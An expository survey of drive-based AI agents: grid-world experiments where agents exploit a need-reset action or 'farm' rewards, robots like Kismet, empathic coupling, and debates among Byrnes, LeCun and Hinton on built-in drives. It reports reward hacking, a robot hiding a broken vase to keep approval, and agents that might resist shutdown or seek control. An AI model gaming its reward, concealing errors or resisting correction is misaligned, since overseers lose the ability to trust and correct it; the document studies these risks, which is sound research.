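In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested language models on simpler tasks that run for many steps. The models had to keep one or several quantities at their targets, balance quantities with diminishing returns, or harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it. They often acted sensibly for many steps and clearly understood the goals, but then began to ignore the targets or to maximize one quantity and neglect the rest. According to a summary that Pihlakas quotes in his post, some trials went well to the end, but a model that had started to maximize usually did not recover.

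A later abstract of *BioBlue* reports that the failures came when the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, was far from full. Running out of memory therefore does not explain them. The abstract suggests that the models increasingly continued the pattern of their own recent actions instead of following the original instructions. Why this happened only when there were several goals is still unknown.

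These models received their targets as instructions, without being trained on a reward for staying near a set point. The experiment shows that describing a set point to a language model is not enough to make it behave like a drive-based agent, but it doesn't test the case for built-in drives. Pihlakas's *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* (2025) proposes fine-tuning language models with rewards of this type, which would be closer to such a test.

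### An action that resets the needs

In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), Chase Metoyer of Northeastern University reports an experiment with a built-in drive and an easy way to cheat it. The experiment used two small grid worlds. In both, the agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door. It then has to reach a goal within 640 steps in DoorKey, or pick up a ball within 270 steps in KeyCorridor. The agent sees only a 7 by 7 patch of the grid and has seven actions. The task reward is nearly 1 for a quick success, 0.1 for a success that takes the whole time limit, and zero for failure.

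The agent also has three needs, which Metoyer calls explore, grasp and open. Each is a number between 0 and 1, with 0 meaning fully satisfied. All three start at 0.5 and grow by a fixed amount on every step. Seeing a new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up an object brings the need to grasp to zero, and opening a door does the same for the need to open. The drive is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the agent receives any fall in the drive as reward, on top of the task reward. For example, picking up the key at the start lowers the drive by 0.5² = 0.25. The needs are meant to lead the agent towards the key and the door.

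The "done" action normally has no effect in these worlds, but in half of the main DoorKey runs, Metoyer made it reset all three needs to zero. The agent could use it at any time without penalty.

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, and their needs grew at a rate of either 1/160 or 1/40 per step. PPO strengthens an action according to its *advantage*, which is how much better it turned out than expected. Many versions rescale the advantages within each small batch of experience so that they always have the same spread. Metoyer ran every combination with and without this *normalization*, using 20 seeds (random starting points for training runs) for each. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time near the end of training.

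| World, growth and normalization | Solved with the reset | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160, on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160, off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40, on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40, off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160, on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey, agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset and in 71 of 80 runs without it. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it appeared in both worlds.

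An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press the reset on 14 per cent of steps. The trained agents pressed it less often than that at the slower growth rate, on 6 or 10 per cent of steps depending on normalization. At the faster rate they pressed it more often, on 27 or 19 per cent, but not compulsively. Their choices were otherwise close to random. They picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent, and most episodes ran almost to the time limit. Metoyer cautiously concludes that PPO failed to learn the task and adjusted its rate of pressing to how fast the needs grew.

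### Why giving up the task was not the best policy

Metoyer shows that ignoring the door was a mistake even by the standard of the agents' own reward. The discounting identity that makes drive reduction work as a reward also limits what an episode can earn from the drive to the drive's starting value, which here is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The reset does not raise this limit, because it only sets the drive to zero, a value the drive could have had anyway. A failed episode earns no task reward, so it earns at most 0.75 in total.

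A successful episode can earn about twice as much. Metoyer computed the shortest solutions for 200 DoorKey layouts, the longest of which took 26 steps. The task reward for a solution of that length is 1 − 0.9 × 26/640 = 0.963, or about 0.75 after discounting at 0.99 per step. Pressing the reset on the first step adds another 0.75, though the needs then start growing again, which lowers the total slightly. On every layout, the best successful path that Metoyer checked used the reset once or twice before going to the goal and earned at least 1.46. The trained agents earned only about 0.7 when Metoyer replayed them on the same layouts.

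So the reward favoured solving the task, and the agent failed because of how it learned. The cap on the drive reward removed the incentive to abandon the task, as Pihlakas's argument would suggest, but it did not ensure that a standard learning algorithm would find the policy the reward favoured. These are separate claims in the safety case, though they are easy to confuse. An agent that planned with an accurate world model would presumably press the reset once or twice and then fetch the key, so this failure is a danger mainly for agents that learn by trial and error. Byrnes's objection, by contrast, applies only to an agent that is good at planning.

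The drive formula partly explains this. At the slower growth rate with normalization, the agents pressed the reset about once every 16 steps. In that time the need to grasp grew back to only 16/160 = 0.1, so picking up the key removed 0.01 from the drive instead of 0.25. The resets therefore took away most of the reward meant to guide the agent to the key and the door.

But losing that guidance can't be the whole explanation, because some agents without any drive did better. With the task reward alone and normalization on, PPO solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 when it had the drive and the reset, and 20 of 20 when it had the drive without the reset. In KeyCorridor it solved all 20 runs with the task reward alone and none with the drive and the reset. In these settings, a satisfaction signal that the agent could fill by itself was worse than no signal. (With normalization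 off, the task reward alone never produced a solution in DoorKey, so there the comparison reveals nothing.)

Metoyer offers a further explanation but did not test it. Even an agent that acts almost at random presses the reset often enough to keep its needs low. The trained agents earned 93 to 96 per cent of the cap in this way, so they had little to learn from the drive except when to press. Each press also brings an immediate reward, whereas an agent acting almost at random seldom reaches the goal. When PPO rescales the advantages in a batch, the many small rewards for pressing may therefore drown out the occasional large one for success. The training logs are consistent with this. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents with the reset reached the goal at some point, half of them within about the first 27,000 of their 2 million steps. Of the 77 that reached it and did not keep solving the task,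 only 7 had begun to learn it before their success declined. The others seem to have reached the goal by chance and learned nothing lasting from it.

### Charging for the reset

Metoyer then subtracted a cost from the reward for every press, in DoorKey with the slower growth rate and normalization on:

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
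| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

A penalty of 0.1 was enough to restore task performance in every run, though the agents learned more slowly than those without a reset. Seven of the 20 still pressed the reset at least once per episode on average.

The reward for pressing suggests why a penalty of 0.01 per press was too small to deter the agents. At that penalty, they pressed about once every 23 steps. If nothing else relieved their needs between presses, each need had grown to 23/160, and a press earned about 3 × (23/160)² = 0.06. This is six times the penalty of 0.01 but less than a penalty of 0.1. The result at 0.1 was a surprise, because Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep pressing and that only about 3 of 20 would solve the task.

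The remedy is easier to apply in a grid world than in a house. Metoyer knew which action was the cheat and could penalize it every time. The makers of the household robot would have to foresee that it might overwrite its battery reading, detect when it did, and prevent it from overwriting the penalty as well.

### Farming

A drive-based agent can also exploit its reward without tampering with its internal readings, by repeating a rewarded act in the world, such as dropping the key and picking it up again. Metoyer calls this *farming*. The need to grasp grows between pick-ups, so every pick-up brings some reward. In wireheading, by contrast, the agent changes its needs directly. Metoyer counted farming only in runs without the reset, because agents that act almost at random also pick things up repeatedly, which looks much the same in the logs.

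Farming became more common as the needs grew faster. In DoorKey with normalization on, no agent farmed at a growth rate of 1/160, but 4 of 20 did at 1/60, 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. An agent that drops the key and picks it up again two steps later gets a reward of only about 0.0002 for the pick-up at a growth rate of 1/160, but 0.01 at 1/20. Farming also accounts for the 9 runs without the reset that failed in the earlier table.

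As with the reset, the agents that farmed had learned a policy that scored poorly on their own reward. The growth of the need raises the drive by as much as each pick-up lowers it, and meanwhile the agent neglects its other needs. At a growth rate of 1/20, the farming agents' needs to explore and to open stayed close to their maximum, and their drive reward per episode was between −1.54 and −1.27.

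Farming was not universal. No drive-based agent farmed in DoorKey with normalization off. In KeyCorridor, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all of them stopped, and every run without the reset solved the task. Metoyer had predicted farming in KeyCorridor too.

One comparison supports the case for bounded rewards. Metoyer gave some agents a fixed bonus for each event, not tied to any need and with no limit on repeats. With normalization off, all 20 of these agents farmed the bonus, and they gained by it. They picked up objects about 297 times per episode and collected about 77 in bonuses, roughly a hundred times the most the drive could ever give.

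### How much weight the experiment can bear

This is one preprint by one researcher, covering one learning algorithm in two small grid worlds. Comparing runs with and without the reset gives strong evidence about those conditions, but not about other algorithms or about robots, which may have no free and permanent reset available.

Metoyer calculated the best policy after the experiments had finished. The cap of 0.75 is proven for any layout, but the claim that solving the task earns more rests on 200 sampled layouts per world. It also assumes an agent that can see the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only part of it. At the fastest growth rate in DoorKey, which Metoyer did not combine with the reset, the shortest path to the goal earned no more than the cap on 35 of the 200 layouts. With one extra drop and pick-up of the key, the path earned more than the cap on every layout.

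Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of tests and reported how all of them turned out, including the 9 of 23 hypotheses that the results did not support. Those 9 included a formula for predicting how many agents would farm and the idea that agents farm because they get stuck in the habit before they first find the goal. Starting agents in the goal room early in training did not reduce farming, which occurred in 10 of 20 agents with this change and 9 of 20 without it. From the third round on, Metoyer also recorded a digital fingerprint of each file of predictions. Readers can use it to check that the published file is the one fingerprinted, but they must rely on Metoyer's account of when the file was written.

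The software also failed to detect when doors opened during the first episode in each of the 16 copies of the world that every run used. Metoyer doesn't know how much this affected the results. Metoyer also used only one value for PPO's entropy coefficient, a setting that rewards an agent for varying its actions. The agents with the reset ended up acting almost at random, so a different value might have changed how many of them learned the task.

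## Drives directed at other people

Metoyer's agents had needs that concerned only views, keys and doors. An agent can also have a need that only another agent can meet, such as the household robot's need for company. It can also have a need that grows when another agent is in trouble. A need for company gives an agent a reason to seek people out, but not to help them.

### Kismet and its caretaker

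Kismet was a robot head with cameras in its eyeballs and motors that moved its eyebrows, ears, eyelids and mouth. In *Infant-like Social Interactions between a Robot and a Human Caretaker*, Breazeal and Scassellati describe the version they had running at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in about 1998. They wanted it to learn from people as an infant learns from its mother, and for that it had to be neither bored nor overwhelmed.

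The robot had three drives, as its designers called them. Each was a number with an acceptable range in the middle, so it was more like one of Ashby's essential variables than one of Hull's drives. The *social* drive moved towards "lonely" when Kismet saw no face, and towards "asocial" when a face came too close or moved too much. The *stimulation* drive ran from "bored" to "confused" and depended on moving things other than faces. *Fatigue* built up while Kismet was awake.

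Kismet's expressions showed whether a drive was getting too little or too much stimulation. Too little stimulation from faces or toys made it look sad. Too much movement from an object made it look afraid, and too much from a face made it look disgusted, then somewhat angry as well if the movement continued. When the stimulation was in the right range, Kismet looked interested, and also happy if a face was in view. A person could therefore tell whether to do more, do less or carry on, but couldn't tell from the sad expression whether Kismet lacked faces or toys.

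In one test run, Kismet started out bored and sad. The experimenter waved a hand gently, and within about 25 seconds the stimulation drive was back in range and Kismet looked interested. After 45 seconds the experimenter switched to large, sweeping waves, and Kismet looked more and more afraid. The experimenter stopped at about 75 seconds, let the fear fade and then waved gently again, and Kismet looked interested again. When the waving ended for good, the sadness returned.

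In another run, the experimenter showed Kismet a plush cow. Kismet detected faces by comparing the brightness of different patches of the image, such as the eyes and the skin around them, which is usually lighter. This method detected the cow's face, so the toy relieved Kismet's loneliness as a person would, and Kismet became lonely again when the experimenter turned the cow's face away. The same method missed 14 faces in 48 photographs of people, including every picture of one bearded subject.

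If a drive reached its limit, Kismet went to sleep, which returned all three drives to their acceptable ranges. Metoyer's agents failed their task when they had a similar reset, but Kismet did not learn at all, so it could not come to overuse its reset.

Breazeal and Scassellati wanted Kismet to learn which expressions made people do what it needed or, in their words, "how to manipulate the caretaker into satisfying its internal drives". They point out that a mother treats her baby's first cries as if they meant something, and because she responds consistently, the baby learns which cries bring which response. They wanted Kismet to learn in the same way, but left this to future work. In the version they tested, the designers had wired each drive to its expressions, and only the human could adjust to the other party. That human was an experimenter who already knew what the expressions meant.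 The tests show that a robot and a cooperative person can together keep the robot's drives in range.

Even if the plan had worked, Kismet would have had no reason to care about its caretaker's well-being. The household robot has the same limitation. It counts minutes near a person, so a minute near an owner lying on the kitchen floor with a broken leg counts the same as a minute near a family at dinner.

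### Making another agent's hunger count

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) tests what it takes for a drive-based agent to help another. It starts from experiments by the primatologist Frans de Waal, in which two capuchin monkeys were separated by a mesh and the one with food shared it.

In their simplest simulation, one agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each is either fed or hungry. A fed agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry on each step, and a hungry one stays hungry until it gets food. On every step the Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner. Its own drive is about 0.05 when it is fed and 3.00 when it is hungry. In two of the four conditions, Yoshida and Man coupled the agents by adding half of the Partner's drive:

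drive = own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive

They ran each condition 20 times, with episodes of up to 2,000 steps:

| Condition | Possessor sees the Partner's state | Partner's drive counts in its own | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food, short episodes |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food, short episodes |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the Partner was hungry; long episodes |
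| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food mostly when the Partner was hungry; long episodes |

The formula explains why seeing the Partner's hunger was not enough. When the Possessor is fed and the Partner is hungry, passing food lowers the Possessor's coupled drive by 0.5 × 2.95, or about 1.5. But the Possessor also skips a meal, which creates a 10 per cent risk that it becomes hungry and its drive rises by 2.95, an average rise of about 0.3. Without the coupling, passing food only raises the Possessor's expected drive, even if it can see that the Partner is hungry.

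An episode ended when either agent had been hungry for ten steps in a row, but a selfish, well-fed Possessor still gained little by keeping the Partner alive. The reward was only the fall in the drive, with no penalty for the end of an episode, and a well-fed Possessor had almost no drive left to reduce. With a separate reward for every step survived, even a selfish Possessor might have learned to feed the Partner, because doing so would prolong the episode.

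The same pattern appeared in two larger worlds. One was a row of five squares with food at the right end and the Partner trapped at the left, so the Possessor had to fetch each meal and carry it over. The other was an open field in which both agents could move, collect food and share it. An agent whose energy fell too low could not move until the other fed it. Accidents had the same effect, and each agent had a 1 in 2,000 chance of one at every step. Coupled agents learned to rescue each other. In one sequence, an agent picks up a food pellet, walks back to its immobile partner and feeds it so that it can move again. Agents without the coupling did not learn to help, even when they could see the other's energy level.

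In all these experiments the simulator supplied the Partner's true state. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, the 2025 version of the work, adds a test in which the Possessor has to infer it. Each agent displays an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed network computes from its energy level. The network is the same in both agents. The Possessor can observe its own energy and its own expression, so it trains a second network, the decoder, to work back from one to the other. It then applies the decoder to the Partner's expression. These are the average lengths of an episode in the row of squares, in steps, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

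| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the Partner's expression, not coupled | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Sees the decoded state, not coupled | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupled only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupled and sees the expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupled and sees the decoded state | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

An agent in this world loses 0.003 units of energy per step and dies 1 unit below its set point, so a Partner that starts at the set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps. The uncoupled Possessors' episodes were about that long, which suggests they gave the Partner almost nothing. Training the decoder clearly helped the Possessors that were coupled and could observe the Partner. For those that were only coupled, the intervals overlap too much to tell whether training helped. Yoshida and Man did not expect an untrained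 decoder to help at all, and they do not explain why it did.

The method works because both agents express hunger in the same way. A household robot could not learn what a frown means by monitoring its own battery level, so it would need another source of information about people.

### Care, or relief from discomfort

The coupled agent feeds its partner because this lowers its own drive. Every action of a drive-based agent lowers its drive or is meant to, so this fact alone does not show whether the agent is selfish or cares about its partner. A better test is whether the agent still helps when it can relieve its own discomfort without helping. Suppose the Possessor could look away, and its estimate of the Partner's hunger then fell to zero. Under the reward formula, it would have no reason to fetch food, since looking away would remove the same discomfort with less effort. This would be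 a form of wireheading. None of the experiments offered such an escape, so their results fit both an agent that acts to keep its partner fed and one that acts to keep its estimate of the partner's hunger low.

Whether the Possessor helps also depends on a weight that the designers chose. If they had set it at −0.5 instead of 0.5, the Possessor would have gained from the Partner's hunger.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that agents which can suffer damage and die have to keep themselves going, and that over long periods the best way to do so is to keep many futures open. They call an agent's capacity to influence the future *empowerment*. Other agents can open or close those futures, so an agent benefits from protecting the agents it depends on. It may also come to treat reliable partners as part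 of itself, because in an uncertain world there is no sharp boundary between what it controls and what it doesn't.

They cite the coupling experiment as support, and conclude that extending an agent's "homeostatic self" to include others seems to help care emerge. The experiment supports that conclusion if care means helping. It doesn't support the earlier steps of the argument, in which vulnerable agents would come to include others without a designer's help. Yoshida and Man wrote the coupling in by hand, and none of the uncoupled agents developed a substitute, even in the field, where each might one day need rescuing. But this isn't strong evidence against the argument, because accidents were rare and the agents discounted at 0.99 per step, so a rescue 500 steps away counted for less than 1 per cent of its value. These agents neither looked as far ahead as the argument assumes nor valued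 empowerment.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite a simulation of an agent that sought to keep its possible paths as varied as possible. The agent had no explicit goal of helping, but it gave up some of its own freedom to let a pet move around. However, it did this when the variety of the pet's states was also counted, so the pet's situation was again part of what the agent maximized.

Care that comes from dependence also loses its basis when the dependence ends. A household robot that looks after its owner because the owner pays the electricity bill no longer has that reason once it can pay the bill itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe this kind of helping as "instrumentally valuable". They intend their idea of a self that expands to include others to provide a more lasting basis for care, but they have not yet tested it. They acknowledge that an agent built to preserve itself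 might resist being switched off. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction because it shares our priorities.

### Whether anyone can write a cost for kindness

LeCun proposes designing a drive into the agent, whereas Christov-Moore and colleagues hope one will emerge. In his proposal, the agent's intrinsic cost would reward praise and human company and make human pain unpleasant for the agent. He compares this aversion to empathy in social animals. He holds that an agent with suitable fixed costs would be both controllable and kind.

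Steven Byrnes disputed this in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). One of his objections is that the other drives in the same module give a robot reasons to gain control. A robot that must keep its battery charged, and that expects people might not always recharge it, has a reason to sweet-talk them or to arrange matters so that it never needs their permission. Avoiding pain and satisfying curiosity create similar reasons. Byrnes argues that dropping these drives would not solve the problem, because curiosity may be essential to learning, and almost any goal, such as designing a better solar cell, is easier to reach with more control. He doesn't think treating the robot well would be enough either. People often return kindness because they have social drives as well as hunger and pain, whereas a sociopath may cooperate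 only until it stops being useful.

The kind drives would therefore have to work, but Byrnes objects that nobody knows what code to write for them. LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes fills in a design himself. In it, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" and "Is a human in pain right now?" A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, in which pain counts negatively. The designers then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

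Byrnes describes a scene that would score almost perfectly, in which people strapped to beds on heroin drips deliriously thank the machine for keeping the drug flowing. He offers it to illustrate how such a score can go wrong, not as a forecast. Kismet's plush cow was a harmless case of the same error, because it met the robot's test for a face but was not a person.

A capable planner makes scoring errors more likely to matter because its search for high-scoring plans can lead it to them. Byrnes imagines a robot that finds films of happy people pleasant to watch, starts editing its own, and discovers that a certain odd texture scores far higher than any real person could. The critic, which predicts future cost, can fail in the same way. If it wrongly predicts a very low cost for one strange plan, a planner that considers enough plans will eventually find that one and choose it. In both cases,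 the agent's own search leads to situations unlike any in the network's training, which the network then has to judge.

One commenter objected that LeCun's cost module receives the world model's internal representation of a scene, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might ease the first problem, but thought it could make labelling harder. If someone feels physically well but is deeply distressed, the right score depends on which of the two the representation describes at that moment, and a human labeller may be unable to tell. Another commenter suggested letting the world model change only slowly, with people checking it between versions. This would make a frozen score more trustworthy, but the agent would adapt less.

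These failures stem from the same problem as with the mouse and the bird, which is that a simple innate circuit cannot refer to concepts the animal has yet to learn. Byrnes thinks people get round it because the learning part of the brain contains many small predictors, which he calls *Thought Assessors*. Each learns to predict one innate reaction from whatever the person is thinking. Laughter is his best-developed example. An innate circuit triggers it when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is basically safe, as when somebody tickles a baby. A predictor of laughter learns which thoughts go with that reaction, and over the years it comes to respond to jokes and awkward silences, which the circuit cannot detect. A crude rule can thus become attached to a sophisticated concept, but which concept depends on experience, so a designer who copied the mechanism would still have to find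 out what the robot had learned to care about. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, neither the biology nor the algorithm is fully worked out.

Byrnes thinks the task may be possible. He guesses that the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would fill hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, and he reasons that code that produces kindness probably exists because people are sometimes kind. He adds that this is not a strong argument, since the code might produce kindness only in someone who grows up in a human body among other humans. His case against the few phrases in LeCun's paper is convincing, but the detailed failures he describes are those of a design he had to supply himself.

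### Hinton's maternal instincts

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, similarly proposed that tech companies give AI models "maternal instincts". He hoped these instincts would counter AI's tendency to seek more control, as Rogelberg (2025) reports in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*. American University's *Hinton and AI* (2025) quotes his summary of the alternatives: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." He gave a baby and its mother as an example of a less intelligent being influencing a more intelligent one.

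According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton's idea was a simplified version of what LeCun himself had advocated for years. He wants to build systems that can act only to achieve set goals within fixed guardrails. His guardrails include subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. He compared these built-in goals to animal instincts.

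The rule about the knife answers part of Byrnes's challenge well. It needs a detector for nearby people, which can make mistakes, as Kismet's did, but engineers can look for those mistakes by testing the robot with people, toys and mannequins. Empathy and subservience are much harder to specify, and calling them guardrails does not explain how to program them.

Hinton's and LeCun's proposals also differ more than LeCun's reply suggests. eWeek's *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity* presents Hinton's idea as an alternative to forcing AI to submit, whereas LeCun wants submission built in. A good mother takes scissors away from her baby even if it protests, and an AI that mothered us might similarly overrule us for our own good.

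Harrison Dupré, in *Mommy Issues*, raises a more basic objection by asking whether a maternal instinct exists at all. If parental care depends heavily on learning and culture, engineers have no single instinct to copy. Parental instincts that are clearly innate can be easy to fool. For example, small birds will keep feeding a cuckoo chick that has pushed their own young out of the nest.

The Asterisk essay is more hopeful, suggesting that Byrnes's theory could turn Hinton's "wacky-sounding idea" into a research programme. Neuroscientists could compare the innate circuits of related species with different social instincts, and look for the signals that make an animal friendly. The essay warns that even a complete understanding of these circuits might not apply to a superintelligent machine.

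Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) takes innate human social and moral drives as a possible starting point for designing safe AI. One of these drives, which he calls "Approval Reward" in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (December 2025), makes people feel good when somebody paying attention to them seems to feel good. This gives them a strong reason to want others to like what they do. But in this simple form the reward depends on how the other person seems to feel, so a household robot that had broken a vase could protect its reward by hiding the pieces.

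## Personality set by the designer

An agent in Yoshida and Man's experiments fed its partner, but reversing the sign of one weight would have made it gain from the partner's hunger instead. An observer would probably call the first version kind and the second spiteful. This suggests a simple theory in which a drive-based agent's personality traits are settings of its drives, which the designer can choose in advance.

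Some psychologists think of human personality in a similar way. In *Cybernetic Big Five Theory*, DeYoung (2014) treats people as goal-directed systems and their traits as variation in the parameters of the mechanisms they use to pursue goals. The "Big Five" are the broad traits psychologists most often use to describe people: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. DeYoung separates traits from "characteristic adaptations", such as the particular goals and strategies a person acquires. For the household robot, the weight on company would be a trait and its liking for blue rugs an adaptation. But DeYoung's parameters include more than the strength of needs, and a theory of people can't show that the simpler version, which varies only that strength, works in a machine.

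### A sociable robot

Suppose two household robots are each 3 units short of energy and 2 units short of company. An hour at the dock removes one unit of the energy deficit, and an hour with the family removes one unit of the company deficit. Their drive is a weighted sum of squares:

drive = energy weight × (energy deficit)² + company weight × (company deficit)²

The robots are identical except that one has a company weight of 1 and the other a company weight of 3. Each chooses the action that lowers its drive most:

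| Energy and company weights | Gain from charging | Gain from company | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 4 − 1 = 3 | Charge |
| 1 and 3 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 3 × (4 − 1) = 9 | Find the family |

An observer who saw one robot go to its dock and the other go to the living room would call the second robot sociable. Any company weight above 5/3 would lead to the same choice, so the observer can't tell from this one evening how sociable it is.

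The sociable robot won't always choose people over charging. If its energy deficit were 6, charging would lower its drive by 36 − 25 = 11, which is more than 9, so it would go to the dock like the other robot. The two robots also behave differently only while they have unmet needs.

A difference in how the robots weight their needs may not show in the total time they spend on each activity. If the needs don't grow during the evening and the robots have five free hours, each will spend three hours at the dock and two with the family, but in a different order. The weights matter most when there isn't time to meet every need. To make a robot spend more time with people even when it has time for everything, the designer would have to raise its set point for company or make that need return faster.

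An experimenter could test the theory by copying the company weight of 3 into another robot. If the trait is the setting, that robot should be sociable too, even in a different house and after different experiences.

### How much the setting explains

Repeatability, the variance between individuals divided by the total variance, measures how much of the variation in the robots' behaviour such a setting could account for. Suppose the makers log how many hours of company each of twenty robots gets per day, and the variance between robots is 4. If the variance within each robot is 1, repeatability is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8, and if it is 12, repeatability is 4 ÷ (4 + 12) = 0.25. The robots differ from each other equally in both cases, but in the second, one day's log is little help in identifying the more sociable robots.

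If the days are independent, averaging over 12 of them reduces the variance within each robot from 12 to 1, which brings the repeatability of the averages back to 0.8. Drive-based agents are likely to need such averaging because their behavior depends so much on what they currently lack.

Repeatability also depends on which robots are in the group. A designer who gives half the robots a company weight of 1 and the other half 100 will probably get a higher figure than one who uses 1 and 1.5. A high figure in a group like this is good evidence that the setting affects behaviour, but it is partly a result of the weights the designer chose.

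### Aldous and its relatives

Designers were giving programs different personalities long before anyone combined drives with deep learning. In 1963, the American psychologist John Loehlin described Aldous, a program of about 750 machine instructions for a Burroughs 205 computer. Loehlin presented Aldous with a situation, and it responded based on what it had stored from earlier situations. Some responses then had further consequences for it.

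*The Computer Simulation of Behavior [Book Review]* (1972) lists Decisive, Hesitant, Radical and Conservative versions of Aldous alongside the original. Loehlin had to define emotion strictly in terms of cues in the environment and a few elementary settings. From these the programs produced moods, mixed emotions, frustration and satisfaction. They also reacted consistently to new objects, which matters because a personality has to carry over to new situations.

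The reviewer also thought an experienced Aldous was as unpredictable as any human. If so, its behaviour varied a good deal between occasions, and its settings only partly explained that behaviour. The variants' names seem to describe how the program reacted and how readily its attitudes changed, rather than how much it needed anything. Aldous therefore supports a looser version of the theory, in which a trait can be any lasting setting, not only the setting of a drive.

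Michael Apter, who wrote the book under review, wanted Aldous to plan as well as react. He also wanted it to be able to change the settings that governed how it acquired and changed attitudes. That would have made the program more like a person who matures, but its traits would have been less permanent, so a Conservative Aldous might not have stayed conservative.

Steve Grand's 1990s game Creatures connected character more closely to needs. Its animals, called norns, have a simulated body chemistry, drives such as hunger, and inherited genes that can differ between norns. Players could train them through emotional interactions, according to Francis, Mehta and Ram (2010) in *Emotional Memory and Adaptive Personalities*. The designers deliberately gave norns short lives so that players would identify with them, and Francis and colleagues point out that this leaves open how well the design would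 have worked over longer periods. The game therefore doesn't show whether a norn's character would have lasted through a longer life.

The Sims, a game from 2000, also gave its characters needs, but they did not have to learn how to meet them, because each object carried a label listing the drives it could satisfy. The label on a refrigerator would draw a nearby hungry character to it, so programmers did not have to write that behaviour separately. In a game like this, changing a drive has a fairly predictable effect on behaviour. The effect is harder to predict when characters learn, and Francis and colleagues report that game developers tended to avoid adaptive characters because they were hard to test and debug.

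Learning can also erase a trait. A household robot designed to be bold might keep getting stuck under the sofa, learn to avoid dark corners and end up looking timid. As a partial remedy, Francis and colleagues propose that the agent monitor its own emotions, compare them with a model of its personality and change its behaviour when the two conflict. They tested parts of their model on a robot pet and an animated character. Emotional learning gave the agents a wider range of behaviour without extra programming, but this doesn't show that they had a stable character.

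### Settings that decide between needs

In agents based on Dietrich Dörner's Psi-theory, a designer can set a personality trait in more than one place. The agents have bodily needs such as food and water, a social need for acceptance, and cognitive needs for certainty and competence. Each need produces an urge proportional to the gap between its current value and its target. The need for acceptance varies between individuals and is adjusted by early experience, so a strong need set by the designer might weaken if the agent's early interactions are friendly.

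The theory also has settings that apply to all needs at once. One is *arousal*, the agent's general readiness to act. Another controls how finely the agent perceives and plans, and a third controls how often it checks its surroundings. The *selection threshold* determines how easily a new motive can displace the current one. Individuals can differ in the usual level of each setting and in how far it moves.

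This example of the selection threshold uses invented numbers. A robot scores each motive by multiplying the urge by its estimated chance of satisfying it. Its energy urge is 3 and its chance of reaching the dock is 0.9, so charging scores 2.7. Its urge for company is 4, but the chance that anyone is free to play is 0.5, so looking for company scores 2. The robot starts to charge. Once its energy urge falls to 2, charging scores 1.8. If the threshold is zero, the robot then leaves the dock to look for the family, but if it is 0.5, the robot stays until charging scores less than 1.5.

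An observer might call the robot with the zero threshold distractible and the other persistent or stubborn. The two robots have the same need for energy and company, but their drives compete differently. A selection threshold would also help stop the walking back and forth between food and water that Pihlakas described.

Joscha Bach implemented Psi-theory in a program called MicroPsi, first in Java and later in Python, and researchers have used it to control robots. Others have fitted the settings of the theory's emotional model to people in behavioural experiments, and the simulated agents then performed much as people of different personality types did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the theory has many free settings, and a model with enough of them can match almost anybody's performance on one task. The evidence would be stronger if settings fitted to a person on one task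 predicted that person's behaviour on another.

Stephen Read and colleagues came to the question from research on human traits. Their 2010 neural network groups a person's motives into systems for approaching good things and avoiding bad ones. In this model, traits are differences in how sensitive these systems are, how active each motive is by default, and how strongly the network inhibits behaviour. This is close to the theory that a trait is a setting of the drives, but it adds general inhibition.

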